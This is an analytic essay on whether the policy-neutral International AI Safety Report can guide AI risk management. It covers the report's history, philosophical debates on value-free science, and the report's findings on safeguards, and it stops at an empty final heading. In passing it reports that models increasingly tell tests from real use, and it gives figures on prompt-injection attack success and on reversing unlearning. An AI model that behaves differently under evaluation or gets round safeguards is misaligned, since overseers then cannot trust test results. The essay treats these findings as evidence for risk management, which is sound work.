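# Can a policy-neutral scientific report guide AI risk management? The case of the International AI Safety Report

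## What is the International AI Safety Report, and why does it make no recommendations?

The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews of the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and how well the known methods of managing those risks work. Governments asked for it in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter Key Updates between the full editions. The report is intended for ministers, officials and others who have to decide what to do about AI, but under the terms of its commission it makes no policy recommendations.

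### The commission

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-nine countries, including China and the United States, took part along with the European Union. They agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day. The terms are in a chair's statement from the UK government, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The writers were to summarise the best existing research without conducting their own, identify where more research was needed, and publish before the next summit. The statement also named Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair the report.

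In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, said the idea was inspired by how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was set up to reach an international scientific consensus. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988 to assess published research on climate change. Its authors review the literature, and government delegates then approve each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line. The IPCC calls its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that it assesses the facts on which a policy decision depends without recommending which policy to adopt.

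The AI report adopted only parts of this model. In February 2024 the British government renamed the project, announced an Expert Advisory Panel of 32 members, and published guiding principles. The government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* describes these principles as inspired by the practice of bodies such as the IPCC. Under the principles, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio decides the scope, picks the writers and has the final say on the wording. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who comment on drafts and can have any remaining disagreement noted, but the text does not need any government's approval.

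Academics and researchers from independent institutes do most of the writing. A secretariat handles the administration, split between Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and Mila, the Montreal research institute with which Bengio has long worked. This puts a government body close to the work, and Bengio wrote in his foreword to the interim edition that Britain's agreement to the scientists' "complete independence" had been important to him. Once the writing is over, the panel's members are to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to *International AI Safety Report*, the UK government notice that lists them.

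### The editions

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in time for the Seoul summit of May 2024. Seventy-five experts contributed, including panel members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. They sorted the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, weapons), malfunctions (unreliable or biased output, loss of human control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs, markets, privacy and the environment). They also reviewed the technical methods for reducing these risks and concluded overall that none gave strong assurance against harm.

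The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was prepared for the Paris summit of February 2025. The number of experts rose to 96, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined the nominating bodies. The report kept the three groups of risks, marked gaps in the evidence more clearly, and added a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

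The report was also out of date in one respect when it was published, because its text covered evidence only up to 5 December 2024. Between that date and publication, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and abstract reasoning. One result was a breakthrough that Bengio said he had thought out of reach until recently. He added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written.

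The Key Updates were introduced because an annual report could not keep up with the field, a problem Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article for the first update. That update came out on 15 October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, according to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025). The second, which the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) dates to 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

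The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. More than 100 experts guided it and a team of over 30 wrote it, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) records nominations from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The missing thirtieth country is the United States. The writers narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do.

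While the range of risks in the Report shrank, the part on managing them grew, bringing the Report closer to the work of the people who might want guidance from it. The relevant chapter was titled "Technical approaches to mitigate risks" in 2024, "Technical approaches to risk management" in 2025 and "Risk management" in 2026, when it had sections on institutional obstacles, companies' practices and how societies can become more resilient.

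As of early December 2026, the 2026 edition appears to be the latest, with no sign of a further Key Update or a date for a third edition. There is now also a second international assessment, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and, according to the United Nations (2026), its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

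### General-purpose AI, safeguards and the evidence dilemma

All the editions are about general-purpose AI, which means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The 2025 edition defines a model as the trained mathematical core, such as GPT-4, and a system as the product built around one or more models, such as the ChatGPT app. A model counts as general-purpose if it can do many different tasks or if developers can adapt it to do them, and it still counts after someone adapts it to a narrower job. The tasks can all be in a single field, so AlphaFold-3, a model for structural biology, qualifies. Programs that do only one thing, such as screening loan applications, are excluded. General-purpose AI is also different from "artificial general intelligence", a term usually kept for a possible future system that matches or beats people at nearly every mental task.

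A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm or to limit the harm. Adversarial training is a technical safeguard in which developers train a model to resist inputs designed to make it misbehave. A Frontier AI Safety Framework is an organisational safeguard, a document in which a company describes the tests and precautions it plans as its models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) reports that at least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

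Decisions about safeguards are hard because of what the report calls the evidence dilemma. The 2025 edition explains that AI can gain abilities suddenly, so a risk may also emerge suddenly. Cheating with AI at school and university, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk emerges, the less useful it is to react afterwards and the more valuable it is to prepare. But while the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure that the risk will emerge at all, and precautions may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting for proof, however, may leave a society unprepared, or too late to do anything.

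Bengio and colleagues restate the dilemma in the 2026 edition, warning more strongly that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. They say the report's overall aim is to help policymakers navigate this dilemma. The UN panel has since described the same dilemma, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The International AI Safety Report mentions two ways to soften the dilemma. Companies or governments can agree in advance on precautions that start automatically once certain evidence of danger appears, or they can require developers to show evidence of safety before a release. Either way, someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and how much harm from a needless precaution is worth accepting to avoid harm from a late one. A review of the research can inform that judgement, but making it also requires a view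 on which mistake is worse.

### The rule against recommendations

The ban on recommendations is older than the first edition, and its wording has changed along the way.

| Document | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, commissioning statement | November 2023 | "will not make policy or regulatory recommendations" |
| UK government, principles and procedures | February 2024 | "neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations" |
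| Bengio, interim edition | May 2024 | "does not comment on what policy options are appropriate responses" |
| Bengio, first full edition | January 2025 | "does not recommend specific policies" |
| Bengio and colleagues, second full edition | February 2026 | "does not make specific policy recommendations" |

The interim wording is the strictest of the three used in the editions. It bars comment on whether an option is appropriate, which rules out recommending the option and arguably also calling it unsuitable. The 2025 phrase forbids less, so a report could still describe what a licensing scheme would cost and probably achieve, as long as it did not urge anyone to adopt it. The word "specific" loosens the rule further by allowing general advice, such as that governments should learn more about the models companies are building.

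It is hard to tell how much of this was intended. The introduction to the 2025 edition uses both the stricter and the looser language. It says that the report does not comment on which policies might be appropriate, and that it aims to be highly relevant to policy "but not in any way prescriptive", which is close to the IPCC's formula. The Key Updates of autumn 2025 already used the 2026 wording, and the 2026 edition adds a disclaimer that neither the Report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. Probably nobody meant to relax the rule, but the later phrases allow more than the interim one did.

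The commissioning documents give no reason for ruling out recommendations. The 2023 statement contrasts making recommendations with helping to "inform both international and domestic policy making", and the 2024 principles simply state the rule. The interim edition is the first to give a reason, which the 2025 edition repeats almost word for word. It says policymakers must choose how to balance the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, and how much caution to show towards risks that remain ambiguous. On this view, the choice belongs to policymakers because the evidence does not settle how cautious a country should be, and scientists have no special standing to decide for it.

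Other reasons are plausible, but they are inferences. The Report does not try to assess the benefits of general-purpose AI, and in 2025 it added that sound policymaking has to consider benefits as well as risks. A recommendation based on the Report alone would therefore leave out benefits that a government needs to weigh, though the Report stops short of saying so. The rule against recommendations may also have been copied from the IPCC. Sunak admired the IPCC for reaching consensus and did not mention its neutrality, but officials who copied its other practices may well have copied that too.

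Politics may also explain why the Report makes no recommendations. The governments at Bletchley Park disagreed about how to regulate AI, and about much else. In his speech, Sunak recalled that some people had opposed inviting China and that others had thought no agreement with China was possible. A report that told these governments what to do would have given each of them a reason to leave. People who defend the Report's neutrality often rely on this argument, and it may well describe what the founders had in mind, but it does not appear in their documents.

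### What "guide" can mean

Some readers miss that the report makes no recommendations. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation, summarised the 2026 edition under the headline *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* and wrote that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk. This mistake is easy to make because, if the evidence shows that each safeguard sometimes fails, a reader who wants fewer failures will take a finding about combining safeguards as advice to combine them.

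The 2025 edition is directly relevant to an official who has to decide whether a company may release a new model based on its own safety tests. It finds that existing tests are mostly spot checks and often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

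These findings can guide the official by informing the decision, because they show that a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They may also narrow the choices by making it hard to defend a rule under which a clean result is enough for release. But ruling that option out also takes a view of how much risk is tolerable, which the findings do not provide, and an official willing to accept a good deal of risk could keep the rule. To select a policy, the official must also consider costs, benefits, law and politics. The options include requiring outside auditors, delaying the release, making the company liable for damage and leaving things as they are.

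The mandate plainly allows the Report to inform officials, and it rules out selecting a policy for them. Its various wordings differ on whether the Report may narrow their choices, and much of the argument about the Report's usefulness concerns this point. The question of whether a policy-neutral report can guide AI risk management therefore has three parts: whether it can inform a decision, narrow the choices, and select one. The answer may differ for each.

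## Can a scientific assessment be neutral about policy?

An assessment can recommend nothing and still favour one policy over another. For example, a road-safety report that gives the death rate for motorcyclists but not for car drivers contains no advice, yet it will probably make readers keener to restrict motorcycles than cars. So the rule against recommendations does not by itself ensure the neutrality "on policy issues" that the British government also promised for the International AI Safety Report in February 2024. Philosophers and social scientists have long argued about whether science can be neutral in this wider sense, and much of the recent argument concerns the IPCC.

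### The IPCC's formula

In 2013 the IPCC described its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive", a line that the geographer Martin Mahony (2023) calls its mantra in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*. Under this formula, an assessment must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and must also be neutral, meaning that it does not favour one policy over another. Readers can usually tell from the text whether an assessment is relevant and whether it prescribes, but neutrality is harder to check because authors can favour a policy through the subjects they cover, the terms they use or the amount of proof they require.

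In *Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC* (Public Affairs Quarterly, 2017), the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown call the IPCC's claim to neutrality extremely misleading and argue that misunderstandings of it have damaged the IPCC's work and image. They would keep the word, but they propose a reading of it that would be defensible as a goal and would fit what the IPCC actually does. They also advise future scientific advisers to choose carefully how they describe their aims. Mahony, citing them, describes the IPCC as telling governments that something needs to be done and that they have a range of options, but not what to do.

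On that reading, the IPCC favours responding to climate change but is neutral about how. It can do this without much offence because nearly every government has joined the UN climate convention, whose parties agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. The International AI Safety Report has no comparable treaty to rely on. If it stated that "something needs to be done" about loss of control over AI, some of the governments that nominate its advisers might well disagree.

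The IPCC was less wary of policy at first. Its parent organisations gave it three objectives in 1988, and one was to formulate "response strategies", as Târziu (2024) notes in *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* During the first assessment, one of its working groups debated policy alternatives. According to Mahony, several developing countries disliked this because participants from richer countries outnumbered theirs and the IPCC looked likely to become the place where the world designed its climate policy. A separate negotiating committee took over that task in 1990 and drafted the climate convention, and the IPCC became more firmly a scientific body. Its neutrality therefore comes partly from a division of labour that suited governments.

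### The "burning embers" diagram

The climate convention does not define "dangerous" interference. A chapter on impacts in the IPCC's third assessment report, published in 2001, included a diagram meant to help, which people came to call the "burning embers". Its bars deepened in colour as temperature rose, marking estimates of when different kinds of impact would set in. The colours blurred into one another to convey uncertainty and to show that the estimates relied partly on expert judgement. The authors wanted to judge the evidence and leave policymakers to decide what counted as dangerous.

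Government reviewers did not accept that the diagram kept the two apart. Mahony recounts that a US reviewer thought even implying that science could inform a judgement of danger was far too close to prescription, while others thought the diagram showed danger beginning too late. The next assessment drew similar objections from an American reviewer, who called the chapter too normative, verging on the "theological", and a German one, who wanted it to engage more closely with 2°C of warming as a possible limit. A draft for the fifth assessment related the diagram to the 1.5°C and 2°C targets, and at the approval session the United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the dotted lines so that the diagram would appear scientifically neutral.

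No version of the chapter could have satisfied both the American and the German reviewer. Mahony concludes that countries have different ideas of where science ends and politics begins, and that scientists and officials have to renegotiate the boundary whenever circumstances change. This is persuasive about the boundary, but it does not mean that the scientific findings are negotiable too. Removing the dotted lines would not have changed any estimate of impacts. It would have made the diagram look more neutral but less useful to anyone comparing the two targets.

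### What an assessment covers

Other critics have found policy preferences in the IPCC's choice of what to analyse. In *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking*, Pollitt and colleagues (2024) argue that the IPCC's effort to avoid prescribing policy has led it to do so. They write that nearly all the economic models behind the IPCC's scenarios assume that a single global carbon price is enough to cut emissions and that any departure from it lowers welfare. These assumptions put regulation and public investment, which some governments prefer, at a disadvantage before anyone has compared the results.

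Scenarios can also make an option look established. Many of those in the fifth assessment relied on burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground, a technology that nobody had proved at the necessary scale. The assessment did not recommend that governments adopt it, but Mahony reports that it has increasingly appeared in national policy scenarios since 2015, and some researchers worry that more radical options are being overlooked.

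Bengio and colleagues state in a footnote that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, which also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio writes in his foreword that the new edition concentrates on emerging risks because uncertainty about them is high, which makes careful analysis especially valuable, and because a narrower scope lets the report complement other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

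These reasons are sensible, but they are also partly judgements about what matters. The 2025 edition covered both privacy and loss of control, while the 2026 edition leaves out privacy. Its readers are likely to think first of rules for testing and releasing the most advanced models, and only later, if at all, of data protection or the energy use of data centres. A report planned around other concerns would have had different chapters. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, for example, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that for India and the Global South AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and he calls fair access to computing power and data essential.

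The writers disclosed the change of scope, and it does not make the remaining findings any less reliable. Brown observes in *For Values in Science* that many defenders of "value-free" science accept that values guide the choice of questions, provided that they stay out of the answers. By that standard the writers did nothing wrong. But policy neutrality is a stricter demand than value-free science, because even faultless answers can push readers towards one policy if somebody with a particular concern chose all the questions.

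### What an assessment calls things

The writer Eryk Salvaggio made a similar complaint in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (July 2026). He objected to the definition of AI in the UN panel's preliminary report, which describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" with varying degrees of autonomy. He compared this with earlier official definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act restored the words about design in 2024, and the UN panel left them out again, along with any mention of objectives.

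Salvaggio argues that the panel, apparently trying to be neutral, left out the people who build AI, and that policies based on its report will overlook them too. He has a point about emphasis. Readers who think of an AI system as something that learns and acts by itself will tend to see a harmful output as the machine's misbehaviour, and rules about machines as the natural response. If they saw the system as a product that a company designed for a purpose, they would think of the company's liability sooner.

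The definition may not do the damage Salvaggio expects. He quotes a passage in which the UN panel identifies "design and deployment decisions" as the primary drivers of harm, so the definition did not stop the panel from reaching that finding. A law can also assign responsibility outside its definition of AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines "providers" and "deployers" separately and places duties on them. Salvaggio also traces the wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk, but a group of 40 experts agreed on it, and the OECD had removed the mention of humans from its own definition three years earlier. His comparison does show that several roughly accurate wordings were available and that they direct attention to different people.

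### How much evidence is enough?

The argument from inductive risk is meant to show that values affect a report's findings as well as its scope and definitions. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, together with the harm each kind of error would do. The argument matters because a defender of neutrality might concede that values affect scope and definitions, which are settled before anyone weighs the evidence, but insist that the findings are free of values.

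The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic statement of the argument. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought little of the usual case against value-free science, which was that scientists choose their problems and have human failings. He wanted to find a value judgement inside scientific method, and he reasoned as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
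2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner argued that people should demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison, because a mistake could kill. They can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence. He noted that the significance levels statisticians commonly use, such as 5%, have no rigid theoretical justification. The choice of level reflects how often people are willing to be wrong, which at the 5% level is about one time in twenty.

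Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and changed its emphasis. Rudner described what scientific method involves, while Douglas was concerned with what scientists ought to do. Brown, drawing on later reconstructions, regards hers as the stronger version. In condensed form it runs:

1. Scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else.
2. They can meet these only if they consider the foreseeable consequences of being wrong.
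3. In some research, error has foreseeable consequences outside science, such as illness or needless expense.
4. Nobody can weigh such consequences without moral or social values.
5. Therefore, in that research, values have a legitimate role in deciding what the evidence supports.

Her main example was research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. A lenient statistical standard makes toxicologists more likely to report an effect where there is none, which would burden industry with pointless regulation, while a strict standard makes them more likely to miss a real effect and leave the public exposed. Rudner and Douglas both think that values should affect only how much evidence scientists require, and that scientists may not accept a claim because they would like it to be true.

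AI companies face the same choice of whether to require proof of danger or proof of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the companies had required proof that the models would help, the same test results would have justified releasing the models without the extra safeguards.

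### A threshold for warning

A little arithmetic makes the value judgement explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *a* the cost of a false alarm and *b* the cost of a missed danger. A warning is mistaken with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. Silence is mistaken with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pb*. Warning is therefore the better choice when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to

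*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Warn when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as high | 10% |
| 99 times as high | 1% |
| One nineteenth as high | 95% |

The last row comes from setting *a*/(*a* + *b*) equal to 0.95, which gives *a* = 19*b*. Anyone who will warn of a danger only when 95% certain of it is acting as if a false alarm were nineteen times as bad as a missed danger. That ratio might be about right for a claim about belt buckles, but few people would say so for a claim about biological weapons.

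This 95% is a probability that the danger exists, which is different from the 5% significance level, a limit on how often a statistical test will report an effect when there is none. The calculation also assumes, for simplicity, that a correct warning has no downside and prevents all the harm. If a warning would prevent only half the harm, perhaps because the available safeguards are weak, the 10% threshold in the table rises to about 18%. So judging when a warning is worthwhile requires some idea of how well the safeguards work.

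None of this shows who should choose *a* and *b*. Rudner's argument implies that scientists should, at least in part. If he is right, a report can hardly be neutral, because its authors' views on which mistakes are worse, and by how much, will have shaped every firm statement in it.

### Leaving the judgement to the reader

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) proposed that scientists could avoid the problem by assigning probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leaving the decisions to other people. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus, which a doctor wants for a child and a vet wants for a pet monkey. Suppose the probability of contamination is 2%. By the thresholds in the table, the doctor, who regards a missed danger as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, should refuse the batch, while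 the vet, who puts the ratio at nine, should use it. A scientist who simply declared the batch safe or unsafe would mislead one of them, but could avoid this by telling both the probability.

This is a strong argument for neutrality in a report read by many governments. Those governments are in the same position as the doctor and the vet. They disagree about how bad a needless restriction on AI would be and how bad a disaster would be, but a probability is useful to all of them.

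Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to report a probability of 2%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is 2%, and so must again decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He admitted that there were others, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and that together they might be fatal to his view.

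The more important difficulty for AI is practical, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, whereas vaccine makers can test samples from many batches. Bengio and colleagues moved closer to Jeffrey's position in 2026 by adding more specific scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. But for many of the risks they discuss, giving a single figure would overstate what anyone knows.

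*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues for neutrality without relying on such figures. Betz agrees that scientists who must give plain answers under uncertainty cannot avoid value judgements, but he denies that policymakers need plain answers. Scientists can report a range, say that an outcome is possible given what they know, or make the finding conditional on an assumption that the reader may reject. They can keep weakening a claim in these ways until it is beyond reasonable doubt, which for Betz means as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic or that coal burns. At the extreme, they can say that they do not know, and that statement can be quite certain.

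Betz takes as his model the IPCC's guidance to its authors on uncertainty, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. Under this guidance, scientists who understand a process poorly should say so. If they know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, or only its order of magnitude, they should report that much, and give a full probability distribution only when the evidence supports one. Betz wants this because he thinks elected institutions should set a society's goals, and experts whose findings contain hidden moral assumptions would take some of that power from them.

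### Objections to hedging

Betz quotes Douglas's earlier objection that a statement about uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that judging it accurate enough means judging that no important harm would follow from the remaining error. Betz replies that this is true of some hedged claims but not all. If a claim is weak enough, the remaining doubt is no more relevant to a decision than doubt about whether coal burns. He seems right, but the claims that most easily meet this condition, such as "it is possible that AI will cause a catastrophe", help decision-makers least.

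Brown builds on this weakness. Hedging a claim makes it more certain but less informative, and somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. That decision depends on what readers need to know and what will happen if they do not learn it, so it involves values too. He adds that scientists make many uncertain choices before they reach any conclusion, such as which data to trust or which model to use, and that these are too numerous and interconnected to hand over to policymakers one by one. In *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, Frisch (2020) makes the ethical objection that scientists who could help people with a considered judgement, but offer only a heavily hedged version of it, are shifting their responsibility onto others.

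The IPCC may not support Betz's argument, either. Stephen John's reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. Technical findings have to reach non-specialists, and a phrase that a statistician reads as cautious may reassure a minister.

*Making Uncertainties Explicit* (Frank, 2017) takes a middle position, arguing that scientists can do what Jeffrey asked when their methods add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. Frank argues that climate science does not meet these conditions. AI safety probably meets them even less well. Models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, so the uncertainty about a test result may be larger than the uncertainty the test was supposed to reduce. Companies and campaigners also have reasons to quote hedged sentences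 selectively.

Brown describes a near consensus among specialists that science cannot and should not be value-free, but Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, contend that the inductive-risk argument shows only that science is fallible, which defenders of the value-free ideal never denied. They argue that scientists can justify their standards of evidence on scientific grounds, and that adding social values would encourage wishful thinking and make agreement harder, because people disagree about values more stubbornly than about evidence. They also separate whether a claim belongs in the body of scientific knowledge from whether to act on it. This is a serious defence of laboratory science, but it applies less well to a report for governments, such as the International AI Safety Report. Uygun Tunç and Tunç themselves note that a more modest version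 of the inductive-risk argument, limited to cases with foreseeable practical consequences, mainly concerns policy advice.

There is still a case for keeping the authors' values out. John argues in another article, *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), that the inductive-risk argument is about what scientists owe to the people they are addressing, and that it does not apply when they address the public at large. They cannot adjust the standard of evidence to suit everyone in a mixed audience, so they have good reason to keep to a single standard that all readers can know in advance. He accepts that his reasons are not purely scientific. A fixed high standard also disadvantages people in places where data are scarce, because fewer findings there will meet it. Evidence of harm to users in the United States will meet the standard sooner than evidence of the same harm in a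 country that few researchers study.

### The neutrality that survives

In *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen interviewed some IPCC authors and found that they tended to treat freedom from values as a guiding ideal, both in advising policymakers and in public debate. If the critics are right, an assessment cannot be value-free, and perhaps should not aim to be. An assessment also cannot be neutral in the sense of helping every policy equally. A finding that safety tests often miss hazards weakens the case for any policy that relies on those tests, even if the authors reached it fairly.

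A scientific assessment can still be even-handed. Its authors can apply the same standard of evidence regardless of whose policy a finding would help, explain how they chose the scope and definitions, and describe the uncertainty well enough for governments with different values of *a* and *b* to apply their own thresholds. An assessment that is neutral in this sense can inform decisions and even narrow the options somewhat, since its authors may report that a measure fails to achieve its own stated aim. They cannot choose among the remaining measures and stay neutral, because that choice would depend on their own view of which mistakes are worse.

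A report that makes no recommendations and applies the same standard of proof to both sides can still favour one policy. Suppose its authors call a model dangerous only if they are 95% sure that it is, and safe only if they are 95% sure of that. They can then say nothing about any model whose probability of being dangerous lies between 5% and 95%. Their silence favours release where companies may release models without permission, and delay where companies need a licence. A government that regards a missed danger as nine times as bad as a false alarm would want to act on a probability of 20%, but it can do so only if the authors tell it what they know about the cases in between. Neutrality therefore requires hedged findings, with hedges precise enough for a reader to compare with a threshold.

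## What do the Report's findings on safeguards tell someone who must manage risk?

An official looking for help with safeguards would turn to the risk management chapter of the 2026 edition, which expands on the Second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Both documents describe dozens of practices and hedge most of what they report about them, usually with words such as "limited" and "uncertain" and rarely with a number that a government could compare with its own threshold for acting. How useful a finding is to an official therefore depends on what kind of statement it is.

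| Kind of finding | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 | Whether the companies follow them |
| Judgement of effectiveness | Technical safeguards are improving "but still show significant limitations" | How well a safeguard has to work |
| Comparison | Several layers of safeguards make a system more robust | How much more robust, and at what cost |
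| Statement of ignorance | It is unclear whether current safeguards will work well enough for more capable systems | What to do in the meantime |

### Facts

In the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 12 companies had a safety framework. In the 2026 edition, they report that 12 companies published or updated one during 2025. These figures count different things, and neither measures whether companies followed their frameworks. Outsiders have had little chance to check, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

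The frameworks also commit companies to different things. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, if a model was rated "high" risk, Meta planned not to release it, OpenAI planned to require safeguards and security controls, and Microsoft planned further review and mitigation. An official who knows only that all three companies have frameworks cannot tell which of them would release a given model.

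Attack statistics also need careful reading, because a success rate means little without the number of attempts. Developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 show that prompt injection attacks, which use inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded less often over time. Attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. A company could then truthfully report that its safeguards stop 93% of attempts, while a security agency could truthfully report that an attacker who tries ten times has an even chance of getting through. The 7% figure is only illustrative, since attackers learn from their failures and real attempts are therefore not independent.

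Some facts are enough to rule out an option. Developers have hoped that "unlearning", a family of techniques for making a model lose dangerous knowledge, would make open-weight models safer to publish. The Key Update reports that people can reverse these techniques by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. A rule that allowed a company to publish a dangerous model because it had applied unlearning would therefore fail to achieve its aim.

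### Judgements of effectiveness

Judging whether a safeguard is effective requires some idea of what it has to achieve, and the Report has become less explicit about this. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, described existing methods as "insufficient to prove that systems are safe", so a reader could ask whether proof was reasonable to expect. In the conclusion of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call current risk management techniques "improving but insufficient" without saying what they are insufficient for.

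The rest of that paragraph makes the verdict harder to interpret. The Report states that contributors disagree about how far current safeguards will prove adequate, but then lists the insufficiency of current techniques among the core findings on which they largely agree. Perhaps they all think that today's techniques fall short of some standard, and disagree about how much this will matter as models improve. If so, an official still needs to know the standard. The Key Update was more cautious and reported only that people disagree significantly about whether current approaches are appropriate or sufficient.

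Findings are more useful when they assess a particular safeguard against a particular threat. The International AI Safety Report rates filters, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. A school and a biosecurity agency could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from this, because the school worries mostly about pupils who come across harmful material by accident, while the agency worries mostly about a few determined people who will spend weeks looking for a way past the filter.

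### Comparisons

Defence-in-depth means combining several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Bengio and colleagues compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease. None works every time, but together they prevent many infections. An AI company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and also filter the model's answers and monitor accounts for suspicious use, while a government controls the sale of laboratory materials that an attacker would need.

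The extra layers help less if they tend to fail together. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if an attack that beats the first safeguard has a 50% chance of beating each of the others, 2.5% get through, which is 25 times as many. Attackers can try to make the layers fail together. The Key Update cites research showing that several layers can fail against a sophisticated attack designed to break each of them. The 2026 edition adds that layering may be less effective against systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, than against accidents and misuse.

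An official can be fairly confident that a second or third safeguard will help against many attacks, but cannot tell from the finding whether it will help enough to be worth adding. A few comparisons do give the size of the effect. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also remove useful abilities.

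### Statements of ignorance

Most sections of the chapter include a passage on gaps in the evidence. These gaps have different causes, which affect what an official can do about them. Researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, and no regulation will change that quickly. Developers do know which safety problems arose while they were building a model and how it performed in their internal tests, but they often do not share this information with outsiders. A government can address this by requiring disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports, although Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to assess in detail what such laws achieve.

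Ignorance also limits how reassuring a good test result should be. Companies often employ red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may not be low even when a red team finds none, because teams with little access or few resources often miss flaws.

The Report's negative findings also need careful reading. It found little concrete evidence that measures such as media literacy programmes reduce harm from AI, but that is not evidence that the measures do not work. A finance ministry looking for savings might easily confuse the two.

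### A regulator considers outside testing

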